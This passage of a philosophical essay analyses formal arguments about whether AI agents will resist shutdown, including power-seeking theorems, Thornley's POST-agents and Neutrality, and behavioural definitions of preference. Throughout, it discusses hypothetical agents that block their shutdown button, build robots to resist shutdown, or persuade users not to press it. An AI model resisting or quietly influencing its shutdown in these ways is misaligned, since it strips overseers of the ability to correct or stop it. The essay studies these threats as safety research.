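Retargetability replaces the linking assumption with a much weaker claim about how choices respond to rewards, but its conclusion is weaker too. "Favours" means only that the agent is more likely to do one thing than the other. An agent that carried on 51 percent of the time would count as favouring carrying on. So would an agent that picked one of the three end states at random, since it would carry on two thirds of the time whatever its rewards. The result for the random agent needs no link between reward and choice, but it gives little reason to fear that agent.

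*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) questions how much such results help us predict what an agent will do. It argues that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks the agent's options, so knowing that power is useful for most goals doesn't help. According to the paper, predictions should be better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

### Goals that fit the training

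Turner and colleagues count reward functions without considering which ones an agent would be likely to learn. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a trained agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, that is consistent with its behavior in training. Many goals can be consistent with the same behavior. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level in training might have learned to reach either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

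Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can now reach. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping two of those rewards gives a goal that fits the training equally well and favours carrying on.

For example, suppose shutdown gives the agent a reward of 5 once, and the only alternative is a state with a reward of 1 that the agent can keep returning to. If later rewards count for somewhat less, the repeated visits might be worth as much as 3 visits now. The agent shuts down, because 5 is more than 3. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and carrying on worth 15, so the agent carries on. If there are n such states to swap with, at least n goals favour carrying on for every goal that favours shutdown. With nine such states, at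 least 90 percent of the goals favour carrying on. Since Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, they conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. An agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests in training might likewise respect them in new situations. This objection is about which goal the agent learns, so it would apply even if the agent always acted on its goal.

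Krakovna and Kramar first infer possible goals from the agent's choices, counting a reward function as compatible with training only if everything the agent does in the training states is optimal for it. In their proof, they then infer a choice from the goal: the swap makes shutdown suboptimal, so the agent chooses something else. They define the agent's policy as optimal *on the training data*, but the new situation is outside that data. The second inference therefore also requires the agent to keep maximising its learned reward in states it has never seen.

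In this result, Krakovna and Kramar keep the idealisation of optimality and add a second, compatibility with training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result less accurately, as moving the idealisation from the first to the second. It also cites Turner's warning that trained policies do not optimise reward. Krakovna and Kramar partly allow for this by letting the learned reward differ from the training reward, but they still require the agent to optimise the reward it learned.

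The argument holds up fairly well if the agent is only nearly optimal. In the example, shutdown was ahead by 2 before the swap, and carrying on was ahead by 14 after it. An agent that settled for anything within 3 of the best could choose either option before the swap but would have to carry on after it. In every such swap, carrying on wins afterwards by at least as much as shutdown won before, because rewards are never negative and the agent can collect the other reward repeatedly. Small errors therefore affect the goals that favour shutdown more than their counterparts that favour carrying on.

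### Thornley's argument that some agents will allow shutdown

In his 2025 paper, Thornley uses the link between preference and choice to argue that certain agents will not resist shutdown. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A POST-agent can prefer one trajectory to another if it would be shut down after the same number of steps in both. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, and it chooses between them stochastically.

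One worry is that such an agent would also choose stochastically between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that capable agents choose between lotteries, and that resisting usually makes early shutdown less likely but not impossible. If resisting gives a 0.01 chance of shutdown at the first step and allowing gives a 0.99 chance, the same lengths are possible either way. He calls such options same-length lotteries and argues that competent agents will always be choosing between them. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never raise that probability by updating on evidence, and it might accept absurd bets against that length.

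Thornley shows that POST, with three further conditions, implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. He then adds the condition that the agent won't pay to change the odds between options when it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, he expects you to refuse to pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. He expects competent agents to refuse similar offers, and he thinks training would encourage this. If a barista were equally likely to hand a coffee-fetching agent either of two identical cups, an agent that paid a bribe to make the cup on the right more likely would be wasting its user's money, so training would discourage it.

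Together, these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, suppose lotteries X and Y have the same possible trajectory lengths. If the agent prefers X to Y given at least one of those lengths, and ranks X at least as high as Y given each of the others, then it deterministically chooses X over Y.

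Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the agent resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip at the first step but is likely to run for longer.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown at step 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if shut down at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of shutdown at step 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips if shut down at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
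| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because Allow yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes at step 2 or step 3.

The POST-agent isn't going wrong by its own standards here, although Thorstad is right that it may make fewer paperclips. Thorstad compares its reasoning to the argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will be better off having kept the money whether or not you go to jail. That argument is bad because keeping the money makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for ten dollars to protect your car, and answers that you should pay because you prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. The POST-agent has no such preference for two paperclips and a later shutdown over one paperclip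 and an earlier shutdown.

### The work that Maximality does

Neutrality covers only choices between two options, so Thornley adds a condition called Maximality to extend the argument to larger option sets. Its first clause is that the agent "deterministically does not choose lotteries that it disprefers to some other available lottery". This is nearly the same as the linking assumption from 2024, with lotteries in place of actions, but here it is named and included among the proof's conditions. The second clause is that the agent chooses stochastically between the remaining lotteries.

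Thornley also assumes that for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing shutdown that Neutrality favours over it. The first clause of Maximality then rules out every way of resisting, so the agent never resists.

This argument requires a stronger link between preference and choice than the First Theorem did. The First Theorem would still hold if we assumed only that an agent chooses an action when it prefers that action to all the others. But suppose an agent can resist shutdown, or can allow it while making paperclips in either of two equally good ways. The agent prefers both of these ways to resisting. It doesn't prefer any one action to all the others, so the weaker assumption doesn't rule out resisting. Small errors can also add up across the options. If there are a hundred ways of resisting and the agent chooses each with probability 0.001, it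 resists a tenth of the time.

The preferences may also be slight. Thornley thinks resisting will almost always use up some of the agent's time, energy or computation, and any cost is enough for Neutrality. But an agent that acted reliably only on strong preferences might ignore a small cost. Thornley suggests raising the cost, for example by training agents to dislike resisting or by pledging not to trade with agents caught resisting. He offers these as ways to make his cost condition true more often, but they would also help if agents were less reliable than he assumes.

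One of Thornley's replies depends on a slight preference in just this way. It answers the objection that an agent might take having resisted successfully as evidence of its own power. The agent might then expect 10 paperclips if it resists and survives to the next step, compared with 3 if it allows shutdown and survives. Resisting is now better given one of the two lengths, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a serious one. The agent might then expect 11 paperclips from a feeble attempt that succeeded, and so would prefer the feeble attempt. The feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of surviving from 0.1 to only 0.1001, whereas the serious one would raise it to 0.9. Yet by Maximality, the agent never makes the serious attempt while the feeble one is available,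 just because it prefers 11 paperclips to 10.

### Weaker predictions and weaker guarantees

The same failure to act on preferences has different consequences for arguments with different conclusions. One version of the paperclip agent maximises expected paperclips and prefers Resist, while another is neutral and prefers Allow. If each takes its less preferred option 5 percent of the time, the maximiser's chance of avoiding shutdown at step 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.86, and the neutral agent's rises from 0.1 to 0.14.

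The two changes are equally large, but the maximiser still resists 95 percent of the time, so predicting that it will resist is still reasonable. Thornley claimed that the neutral agent *never* resists, and now it resists 5 percent of the time, which could matter a lot over many choices. The consequences of a mistake also differ. People can examine and retrain an agent that wants to carry on but allows shutdown by mistake, whereas they may lose the chance to correct an agent that was supposed to allow shutdown but resists by mistake.

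| Argument | Conclusion | Where preference becomes choice | If the agent is only nearly optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | The agent can be indifferent to shutdown | It maximises expected utility | It may block the button despite a small cost |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The robot lets a rational person decide | The robot is rational | It may act without asking, especially if confident |
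| Turner and colleagues | Most rewards make avoiding shutdown optimal | The policy is optimal | Fewer rewards guarantee that it avoids shutdown |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Most learned goals lead to avoiding shutdown | It maximises its learned reward in new states | Goals that favour shutdown are affected most |
| Thornley (2025) | The agent never resists when resisting is costly | Maximality | It may resist, especially if the cost is small |

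Carey and Everitt avoid linking preference to choice by stating their guarantee in terms of behaviour. The agent must shut down with probability 1 when a person asks it to, and must ensure that she asks whenever letting it continue would be worse for her than shutting it down. Shutting it down must also never leave her below a neutral baseline of 0. They prove that her expected utility is then at least 0. They present this as easier to test than a condition on the agent's intentions or incentives, since it doesn't assume that the agent maximises anything. But the guarantee still requires the agent to be fully reliable. If shutting down is worth 0 to her, continuing is worth −1000, and the agent obeys 99 percent of the time, her expected utility is −10.

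Agents can fail to act on their preferences in systematic ways. The agent in the previous section that prefers Prevent but always chooses Leave is safe because it never acts on its preference. Another agent might prefer to allow shutdown but have a habit, learned in training, of working around interruptions. It would be dangerous despite having the preferences Thornley wants. So people who doubt the linking assumption can't use that doubt to dismiss the First Theorem and then rely on Maximality to show that POST-agents are safe. They would need a reason to think that agents act reliably on a preference for allowing shutdown but not on a preference for preventing it.

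Reliable choice can also make a POST-agent less safe. Thornley describes a money-making agent that is about to see the result of a coin toss. Before it does, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the result is good. With or without the robot, the agent expects $2 if shutdown comes at step 3. But the robot raises what it expects if shutdown comes at step 4 from $2.50 to about $3.33, because a larger share of the trajectories that last that long are now profitable. If the robot costs nothing, a neutral agent deterministically builds it. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to be a serious problem, because the agent has to be able to commit itself in advance and a large enough cost would deter it.

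## Defining preference as reliable choice

In his later work, Thornley makes the link between preference and choice true by definition. In his 2025 paper on POST-agents, he says an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. He calls this a behavioural notion of preference. The companion piece uses nearly the same definition, with "reliably" in place of "deterministically".

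The two clauses cover every case, because an agent choosing between X and Y either chooses X with probability 1, chooses Y with probability 1, or has some chance of choosing each. So an agent can't prefer X to Y and sometimes choose Y.

Thornley is willing to treat "preference" as a technical term, and he doesn't claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour. He uses the word this way because the agent's behaviour is what matters for shutdown. On this definition, a man who keeps paying for a gym he never uses prefers paying to cancelling, which sounds wrong but doesn't conflict with anything Thornley claims.

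In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) give four reasons for defining preference as reliable choice. Decision theorists often define preference by behaviour, and doing so makes the word a useful shorthand. The definition also fits how we talk about people: someone who chooses X over Y 100 percent of the time seems to prefer it, and someone who chooses it 60 percent of the time seems not to. Most important, in their view, the definition draws attention to the behaviour they want to train, stochastic choice between trajectory lengths, which they expect to stop agents from giving anything up to change when they shut down. Their comparison of 100 percent with 60 percent leaves out the rates in between, which are the hardest cases for the definition.

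The definition also leads Thornley to start from strict preference in the companion piece, instead of from weak preference as in the 2024 paper. Weak preference is complicated to define in terms of dispositions to choose. If someone picks each of two envelopes half the time, we can't tell from those frequencies whether she ranks them equally or can't rank them at all. Thornley tells the two cases apart by improving or worsening one envelope.

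### Revealed preference theory and its critics

Economists have defined preference by choice since the 1930s. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer demand that didn't rely on utility, which nobody could observe. He required only that choices be consistent: if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she doesn't buy the second when she could afford the first. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), wanted to determine what a person prefers from her decisions rather than her answers to introspective questions. He suggested detecting indifference by adding a small bonus to one option and seeing whether she then chooses it. Thornley's test with improved and worsened envelopes works the same way.

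Amartya Sen criticised this approach in a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. He discussed Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If it had eaten from one of them, a revealed preference theorist would have inferred that it considered that haystack at least as good as the other, although it had reached no such view. Sen also argued that consistency conditions like Samuelson's are plausible only because we already think of choices as expressing preferences. (His later work on commitment raises the further possibility that people knowingly choose against their preferences.)

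Thornley's definition partly answers the first objection. A donkey that sometimes goes left and sometimes right lacks a preference, and we can add hay to one side to find out whether it is indifferent. But a donkey that can't compare the haystacks and always goes left out of habit still counts as preferring the left one. The second objection matters more for the shutdown theorems. If preferences are only patterns of choice, it is less clear why we should expect them to be transitive. Thornley answers that developers can train agents to choose consistently, and he expects agents that pursue goals competently to do so anyway.

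Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2011), argues that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the person believes. Suppose the commuter walks to the bus stop because she hasn't heard that the eight o'clock bus now leaves at nine. She has unknowingly chosen an hour's wait over a taxi, but she doesn't prefer the wait. Similarly, an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone might not care about being shut down, or it might believe the button is disconnected. Its choice depends on both its beliefs and its preferences, so we can't work out either from the choice alone.

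Johanna Thoma replies in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) that this shows only that we need the agent's beliefs to describe the options. Once we describe the commuter's options as she sees them, her preference can still be just a disposition to choose one over another. This suits Thornley's framework, where lotteries already consist of the agent's own beliefs. But it means we can't apply his definition by watching behaviour alone.

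A commenter on the companion piece raises the related difficulty that it is harder to train an agent to rank lotteries in a certain way if the lotteries depend on the agent's beliefs. Thornley replies that we can be confident about some of those beliefs because an agent needs them to do well in training. For instance, it must believe that resources it spends resisting shutdown are no longer available for its goals. This is a good answer for general beliefs of that kind, but it helps less in finding out whether an agent thinks a particular button works.

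### Choices between more than two options

A shutdown-influencing state has three actions, but the definition of preference is about choices between two. Suppose an agent always chooses Prevent when the only alternative is Leave or the only alternative is Cause. It then prefers Prevent to both, but we still don't know what it does when all three are available. Some people order a large coffee when the only other size is small, but a medium when there are three sizes. An agent that likewise took the middle option whenever it had three might choose Leave, which is between Prevent and Cause in its effect on the button. Its choices between pairs could satisfy all six conditions of the First Theorem, and it would still leave the button alone when it had all three actions.

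Option Set Independence requires that an agent's preferences not vary with what else is available. On the behavioural definition, every agent meets this condition, so it doesn't exclude the agent described here. Whether an agent prefers Prevent to Leave depends only on what it does when those are the only two options, so adding Cause can change its choice but not its preference.

The definition guarantees the link between preference and choice only when an agent is choosing between two options. In larger option sets, the link is an assumption that an agent could violate. Thornley therefore needs Maximality, whose first clause serves as the linking assumption for those sets.

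We could instead define an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the other options are. The linking assumption would then be true by definition for option sets of every size. But the agent that takes the middle option would no longer count as preferring Prevent to Leave, so it would not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Conditions about preference become claims about behaviour

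In the 2025 paper, Thornley restates transitivity as a condition on behaviour. If an agent deterministically chooses X over Y and Y over Z, then it deterministically chooses X over Z. Anyone who can run the agent can test this condition, and it could turn out to be false. Thornley likes such conditions because they are simple. He thinks developers could very plausibly train agents to satisfy them, whereas training an agent to always do what people want is much harder because human preferences are complex.

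No finite number of trials can establish that an agent's choice is deterministic. An agent with a 1 percent chance of choosing Leave on each occasion would choose Prevent 300 times in a row about 5 percent of the time.

Some conditions also become less plausible when we read them as claims about choice. According to Better Chances, an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down also prefers a higher chance of carrying on to a lower one. This is hard to deny as a claim about how an agent ranks lotteries. On the behavioural definition, though, it implies that if an agent always chooses carrying on over shutting down, it also always chooses a 0.501 chance of carrying on over a 0.5 chance, and would do so even if the difference were one in a billion.

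Suppose an agent chooses reliably when two options differ in expected utility by at least 1, and otherwise picks at random. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, a 0.501 chance of carrying on is worth only 0.01 more than a 0.5 chance. The agent therefore picks between them at random, which violates Better Chances, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. But the agent would still choose Prevent every time in the earlier example, where Prevent was worth 9.5, Leave 5 and Cause 0.5, because Prevent is worth more than either alternative by over 1.

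The same agent also counts as having incomplete preferences. It picks at random between an option worth 10 and an option worth 9.5. If we improve the second option to 10.5, the agent always chooses the improved version over the original, but it still picks at random between 10.5 and 10. By Thornley's test, this is a preferential gap. Yet the agent assigns a utility to every option and only fails to act on small differences. A gap of this kind wouldn't make it safe to shut down, because it would reliably give something up to avoid shutdown whenever enough was at stake. POST is much more demanding, because the agent's lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths has to remain after every improvement, however large.

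Agents that choose too regularly cause the opposite problem. Thornley notes that agents trained to perfection in an ordinary Markov decision process may choose deterministically in every state, and that such agents have complete preferences by his definition. If such an agent always takes the left of two identical cups of coffee, it counts as preferring the left cup. An agent that breaks every tie by a fixed rule is therefore never indifferent between two options. But the First Theorem requires indifference between trajectories that differ only in what the agent did to its button. An expected utility maximiser with a fixed rule for ties would violate this condition but would still choose Prevent whenever Prevent had the highest expected utility.

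On the behavioural reading, the theorem applies only to agents that randomise when two options are exactly equal and never when one is even slightly better. The 2024 paper avoids this odd requirement by leaving preference undefined, but it then needs the linking assumption to draw any conclusions about choice.

### An agent that chooses Prevent 99 times in 100

Suppose an agent that can only choose between Prevent and Leave chooses Prevent 99 times in 100. Most people would say that it wants to stop anyone from pressing its button. By the behavioural definition, it has no preference between the two actions, just like an agent that tosses a coin.

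The First Theorem implies nothing about this agent. If the agent also chooses carrying on over shutting down only 99 times in 100, it doesn't prefer the unpressed outcome, so the theorem, which is about agents that have a preference between the two outcomes, doesn't apply. If it chooses carrying on every time, it does prefer the unpressed outcome, but it must violate at least one of the six conditions, because together they imply that it prefers Prevent to Leave, which this agent doesn't.

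Under the behavioural definition, we have to ask whether the agent prefers anything in the required sense. This doubt is as large as the one we had when preference was undefined, which was whether an agent that prefers Prevent will choose it. The engineer from the earlier example was 90 percent sure of her agent's ranking and saw a 30 percent chance that it wouldn't act on it, so she could be at most 37 percent confident that it would leave its button alone. Suppose she now counts the agent as meeting the conditions only if it both ranks its options in the required way and reliably acts on the ranking. The probability of that is 70 percent of 90 percent, or 63 percent, so the limit is still 37 percent.

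An agent can also violate a condition and still resist shutdown, as the agent in this example does by trying to block its button almost every time. In the 2024 paper, Thornley partly guards against assuming that any violation is reassuring by also asking whether violating each condition would help keep the agent shutdownable.

Neural networks make the problem hard to avoid. Many of them convert their final activations into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every available action a nonzero chance. A network that samples its actions from those probabilities never chooses anything deterministically, so under a strict reading of the definition it has no preferences. Thornley is less strict in the discussion below the companion piece, where he describes an agent as choosing "(near-)deterministically" when one neuron in the final layer activates much more than all the others.

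We could make this precise by counting any choice with a probability of at least 0.99 as a preference. The agent above would then prefer Prevent to Leave, but the definition would no longer imply that it never chooses Leave. An agent that chose Prevent 98 times in 100 would still lack a preference, although it is almost as worrying.

A graded measure avoids drawing such a line. Thornley and colleagues measure how neutral their trained agents are by the Shannon entropy of each agent's choice between trajectory lengths, which is higher the less predictable the choice is. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1. One that chooses the longer 60 percent of the time scores about 0.97, and one that chooses it 99 percent of the time scores about 0.08. All three lack a preference by the definition, but the third is far less neutral than the other two.

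### What an agent does when it lacks a preference

On Thornley's definition, an agent that lacks a preference chooses stochastically. Other writers expect it to stay with what it has. In Truman Bewley's theory of choice under uncertainty, a person with incomplete preferences keeps to the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) and his later post with David Lorell, *Why Not Subagents?*, similarly treat an agent as lacking a preference between two things if it wouldn't trade either for the other. Thornley objects that some option sets have no obvious status quo.

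The two views predict different behaviour from agents with the same gaps in their preferences. Suppose a customer is holding mint choc chip, which she prefers to plain mint, and has no preference between either of them and pistachio. Someone offers to swap her mint choc chip for pistachio and, if she accepts, offers to swap the pistachio for plain mint. If she accepts each offer half the time, she ends up with plain mint a quarter of the time, although she would never have swapped mint choc chip for it directly. If she keeps to the status quo, she keeps her mint choc chip.

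But keeping to the status quo can also keep her from getting something she prefers. If she starts with plain mint and the same two swaps are available in reverse, she refuses the pistachio and never gets the mint choc chip. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent in this position has a reason to commit in advance to making both swaps. It would then act as if its preferences were more complete.

This matters for shutdown because Thornley relies on gaps between trajectories of different lengths, and an agent that closed them might start to resist shutdown. He replies that an agent can avoid bad sequences of trades by making a plan and sticking to it, without closing any gaps. But in a footnote to the companion piece, he acknowledges that agents could also protect themselves by completing their preferences, and says that how to prevent this still needs to be addressed.

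The two views also disagree about cases where an agent can influence shutdown without giving anything up. One commenter on the companion piece imagines a very persuasive model that can finish a sentence in two ways. Both serve its current goal equally well, but one makes the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. The model gives nothing up by choosing that one, so a rule against making sacrifices to delay shutdown doesn't exclude it. Thornley replies that people can probably arrange things so that preventing shutdown always requires the agent to give something up. If they can't, an agent with no preference would choose stochastically, and over many opportunities it wouldn't reliably delay shutdown rather than hasten it.

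That is somewhat reassuring, but such an agent would still interfere often. If it had ten opportunities to delay shutdown without giving anything up, and took each with probability one half, it would almost certainly take at least one. An agent that kept to the status quo would take none, provided that the status quo was defined as the chance that the button is pressed if the agent doesn't interfere. If the status quo was instead that the agent is running, the same rule might lead it to keep running when someone asked it to stop. When the model chooses how to finish its sentence, neither ending is the status quo, which is the difficulty Thornley raised.

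Even if an agent chooses stochastically, we might doubt that we can infer anything from this about what it would make sacrifices for. In current neural networks, the randomness enters only at the last step, when the system samples an action from probabilities that the network has computed deterministically. Thornley first gives what he calls a "dissatisfying semantic note" that, by his definition, stochastic choice is a lack of preference however the system produces it. He then says this leaves open the important question of whether an agent that chooses stochastically between different lengths will refuse to make sacrifices to change their probabilities, though he thinks it will.

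Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't reliably choose either of two options won't pay to make one of them more likely. One reason they give is that the agent could get the same result for free. Suppose a customer chooses freely between pistachio and mint ice cream on Mondays and picks each half the time. On Tuesdays a wheel gives her each flavour with probability 0.5, and she pays the server a dollar to raise the chance of pistachio to 0.9. She could get pistachio just as often overall, without paying, by choosing it 90 percent of the time on Mondays. Thornley and colleagues expect training to push advanced agents away from wasteful policies like hers.

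The argument is much weaker for a customer who picks pistachio 99 percent of the time on Mondays. Even if she always picked it on Mondays, she could skip the bribe on only one Tuesday in 40 and still get pistachio as often as before. Paying every week wastes an average of two and a half cents a week instead of a dollar, so training would put far less pressure on her to stop. She may also pick mint only by mistake, in which case paying for pistachio makes sense. By the definition, both customers lack a preference between the flavours.

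## Philosophical cases in which preference and choice come apart

If we define preference as reliable choice, an agent can't prefer one of two options and choose the other. Thornley's 2024 paper leaves preference undefined, so we can ask whether an agent might prefer Prevent, in a sense not only about choice, and still do something else. Philosophers have described several kinds of case in which people seem to prefer one option and choose another. They were writing about human action or dispositions in general, so using their cases against the linking assumption means applying them to AI shutdown for aaim they weren't written for. Thorstad criticises the First Theorem directly, but on other grounds.

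### Weakness of will

In his 1970 essay *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?*, Donald Davidson used an example to show that people can act against their better judgement without giving in to pleasure. A man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one missed night will hardly matter, and getting up may spoil his sleep. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

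Such actions are puzzling because two plausible principles, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), seem to rule them out. The first, P1, is that if an agent wants to do a more than b and believes himself free to do either, he will intentionally do a if he intentionally does either. The second, P2, is that if an agent judges that a would be better than b, he wants to do a more than b.

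P1 is close to the linking assumption but has two qualifications that Thornley's version lacks. One is that the agent believes himself free to do either thing. Suppose an agent could block its shutdown button by editing a file, and would expect good results from the edit, but wrongly believes it can't make the edit. P1 implies nothing about this agent. The linking assumption covers every action that is actually available, so it implies that the agent won't leave the file alone.

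The other qualification is that P1 concerns only what agents do intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* describes someone who decides not to turn on the light while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes and hits the switch. This is no exception to P1, because he didn't turn on the light intentionally. We might also say that he didn't *choose* to turn it on, in which case he is no exception to the linking assumption either. But the qualification matters for shutdown, because an agent can leave the shutdown button alone without intending anything. An agent that is absorbed in a calculation and never considers its button takes the action Leave. If it prefers Prevent, its behavior is consistent with P1 but violates the linking assumption.

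P1 is strong enough for the First Theorem when an agent believes that it is free to take any of its options and intentionally takes one. If such an agent wants Prevent more than Leave and more than Cause, applying P1 to each pair shows that it takes Prevent. P1 isn't stated in terms of probabilities, but it has no exceptions, so under these conditions it is as demanding as Thornley's assumption.

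The man who brushes his teeth against his better judgement is a counterexample to the link between preference and choice if preferring something means judging it better. The usual reply is that he did what he most wanted, even though he judged something else better. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) gives this reply, keeping P1, which links wanting to acting, and rejecting P2, which links judging to wanting. *Akrasia, reasons, and causes* also rejects P2, and adds that how far people's motivation follows their judgement depends partly on their self-control. Alfred Mele, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, points out that a reward that seems close can motivate people out of proportion to the value they place on it.

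Davidson keeps both principles. He distinguishes judging that a is better in light of all the reasons one has considered from judging outright that a is better. The Encyclopedia compares the first judgement to that of a detective who sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but hasn't yet concluded that Mustard did it. On Davidson's account, the weak-willed person makes only the first judgement, and P2 applies only to the second. Many philosophers find this unconvincing because of cases like Michael Bratman's Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start. Sam tells a friend that he thinks it would be best to abstain, and keeps drinking. He seems to have drawn his conclusion and ignored it. Sam is a problem for P2, but we can still say that he wanted the wine more.

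This reply preserves the link between preference and choice, but it has two problems. If our only evidence that Sam wanted the wine more is that he drank it, we are close to defining preference as choice. The reply also makes the six conditions harder to accept. Better Chances, for example, is plausible as a claim about judgement but less so as a claim about motivation, since someone could judge a slightly higher chance of carrying on to be better and feel no more drawn to it. The First Theorem needs a single relation that both satisfies the conditions and reliably leads to choice. Since the conditions are more plausible for judgement and the link is more plausible for motivation, an argument might switch between these two senses of "preference", but it then wouldn't establish the theorem's conclusion.

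A familiar cause of weakness of will is a smaller reward close at hand. The Third Theorem's example offers one, in a choice between 50 facts now and 101 later, but a shutdown-influencing state doesn't. The man in bed shows that weakness doesn't require temptation, though. He acts on a sense of what one ought to do that is too strong for him, even though he judges that it doesn't apply tonight. An agent trained to leave buttons alone could be in much the same position.

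### Masked dispositions

A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone dropped it. The foam masks its fragility. If a preference is a disposition to choose, perhaps something can mask a preference too, so that an agent has the preference but never acts on it.

Philosophers used to analyse dispositions with simple conditionals, so that a glass counted as fragile if it would break when struck. C. B. Martin attacked this analysis in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). He imagined a device that could switch a wire between live and dead at the moment something touched it. If the device made a live wire go dead on every contact, no current would ever flow, but the wire would still be live the rest of the time. David Lewis responded in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would cause the response,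 provided the object kept that property for long enough. Martin's wire is not a counterexample to this analysis, because it loses the relevant property when touched. Alexander Bird then argued in *Dispositions and Antidotes* (1998) that Lewis's condition isn't enough, since someone who swallows a poison and then an antidote may survive even though the poison kept all its properties.

Thornley defines preference behaviourally, as what the agent would choose, and Martin attacked definitions of this form. The definition is harmless if "preference" is only a technical term. But if preference is an inner state, Martin's and Bird's cases suggest two ways an agent could prefer to interfere with its shutdown button and still not do so.

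An agent like Martin's wire loses its preference for Prevent when it comes across the button. Because it no longer has that preference when it chooses, it satisfies the linking assumption and the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent like Bird's poisoned patient keeps the preference, but a filter stops the preference from producing an attempt to interfere with the button. This agent seems to prefer Prevent and choose Leave.

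The best reply is that the filter makes Prevent unavailable. The linking assumption covers only available actions, and a state counts as shutdown-influencing only if all three actions are available. If a locked steel door keeps a robot from reaching its button, we wouldn't say that the robot fails to act on its preference. We could treat a filter in the agent's software the same way.

That reply works well for barriers outside the agent but less well for barriers inside it. If anything that reliably stops an agent from doing something makes that thing unavailable, then habits and trained inhibitions make options unavailable too. The linking assumption can then never be false, because whatever an agent reliably fails to choose counts as unavailable. Philosophers disagree about a similar question for dispositions. Randolph Clarke has argued that something inside an object can stop it from manifesting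 a disposition it has, while Sungho Choi has argued that such an object lacks the disposition. The reply has more trouble with an imperfect filter. If the agent tries to block the button on 1 occasion in 100, it evidently could block the button, yet it leaves the button alone 99 times in 100.

One reading of the assumption is compatible with masks. In his appendix, Thornley describes the assumption as linking preferences to "choice-dispositions". If it means only that an agent that prefers Prevent is *disposed* to choose Prevent, a masked agent satisfies it. But the theorem would then establish only that the agent has that disposition, just as a packed glass is still disposed to break. Thornley concludes that the agent reliably chooses Prevent, which requires the assumption to be about what the agent would actually do.

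### Commitment

Amartya Sen argues against the link between preference and choice by describing people who know what they prefer and are free to choose it, but choose something else on principle. In *Rational Fools* (1977) he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels ill at the thought of torture acts from sympathy when she tries to stop it, because stopping it makes her better off. Someone who isn't made worse off by the thought, but believes torture is wrong and is ready to act to stop it, acts from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes commitment as choosing something that leads to an outcome we don't subjectively prefer.

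Sen illustrates the gap between preference and choice with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one anyway. This reply would be fair if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend do well. But if he would have taken it out of politeness, he would have chosen the apple he liked less.

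Daniel Hausman, who treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, replies that the boy's politeness should count as part of his preferences. On this view, an agent's preferences depend on everything that matters to him in choosing, including duty and manners as well as his own benefit. The boy likes the large apple better but, all things considered, prefers to take the small one and be polite. Hausman defends this view partly on the practical ground that if preferences exclude commitments, knowing what someone believes and prefers doesn't tell us what he will do. We would also need a theory of how preferences and commitments combine.

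Part of this dispute is about what "preference" means. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists expect one ranking to show a person's interests, welfare, idea of what he should do, and actual choices. Hausman can agree that these are different things and reserve "preference" for the ranking that, together with beliefs, explains choice. Sen would instead replace the single ranking with a richer structure that includes rankings of rankings, so that a person can prefer to have different preferences.

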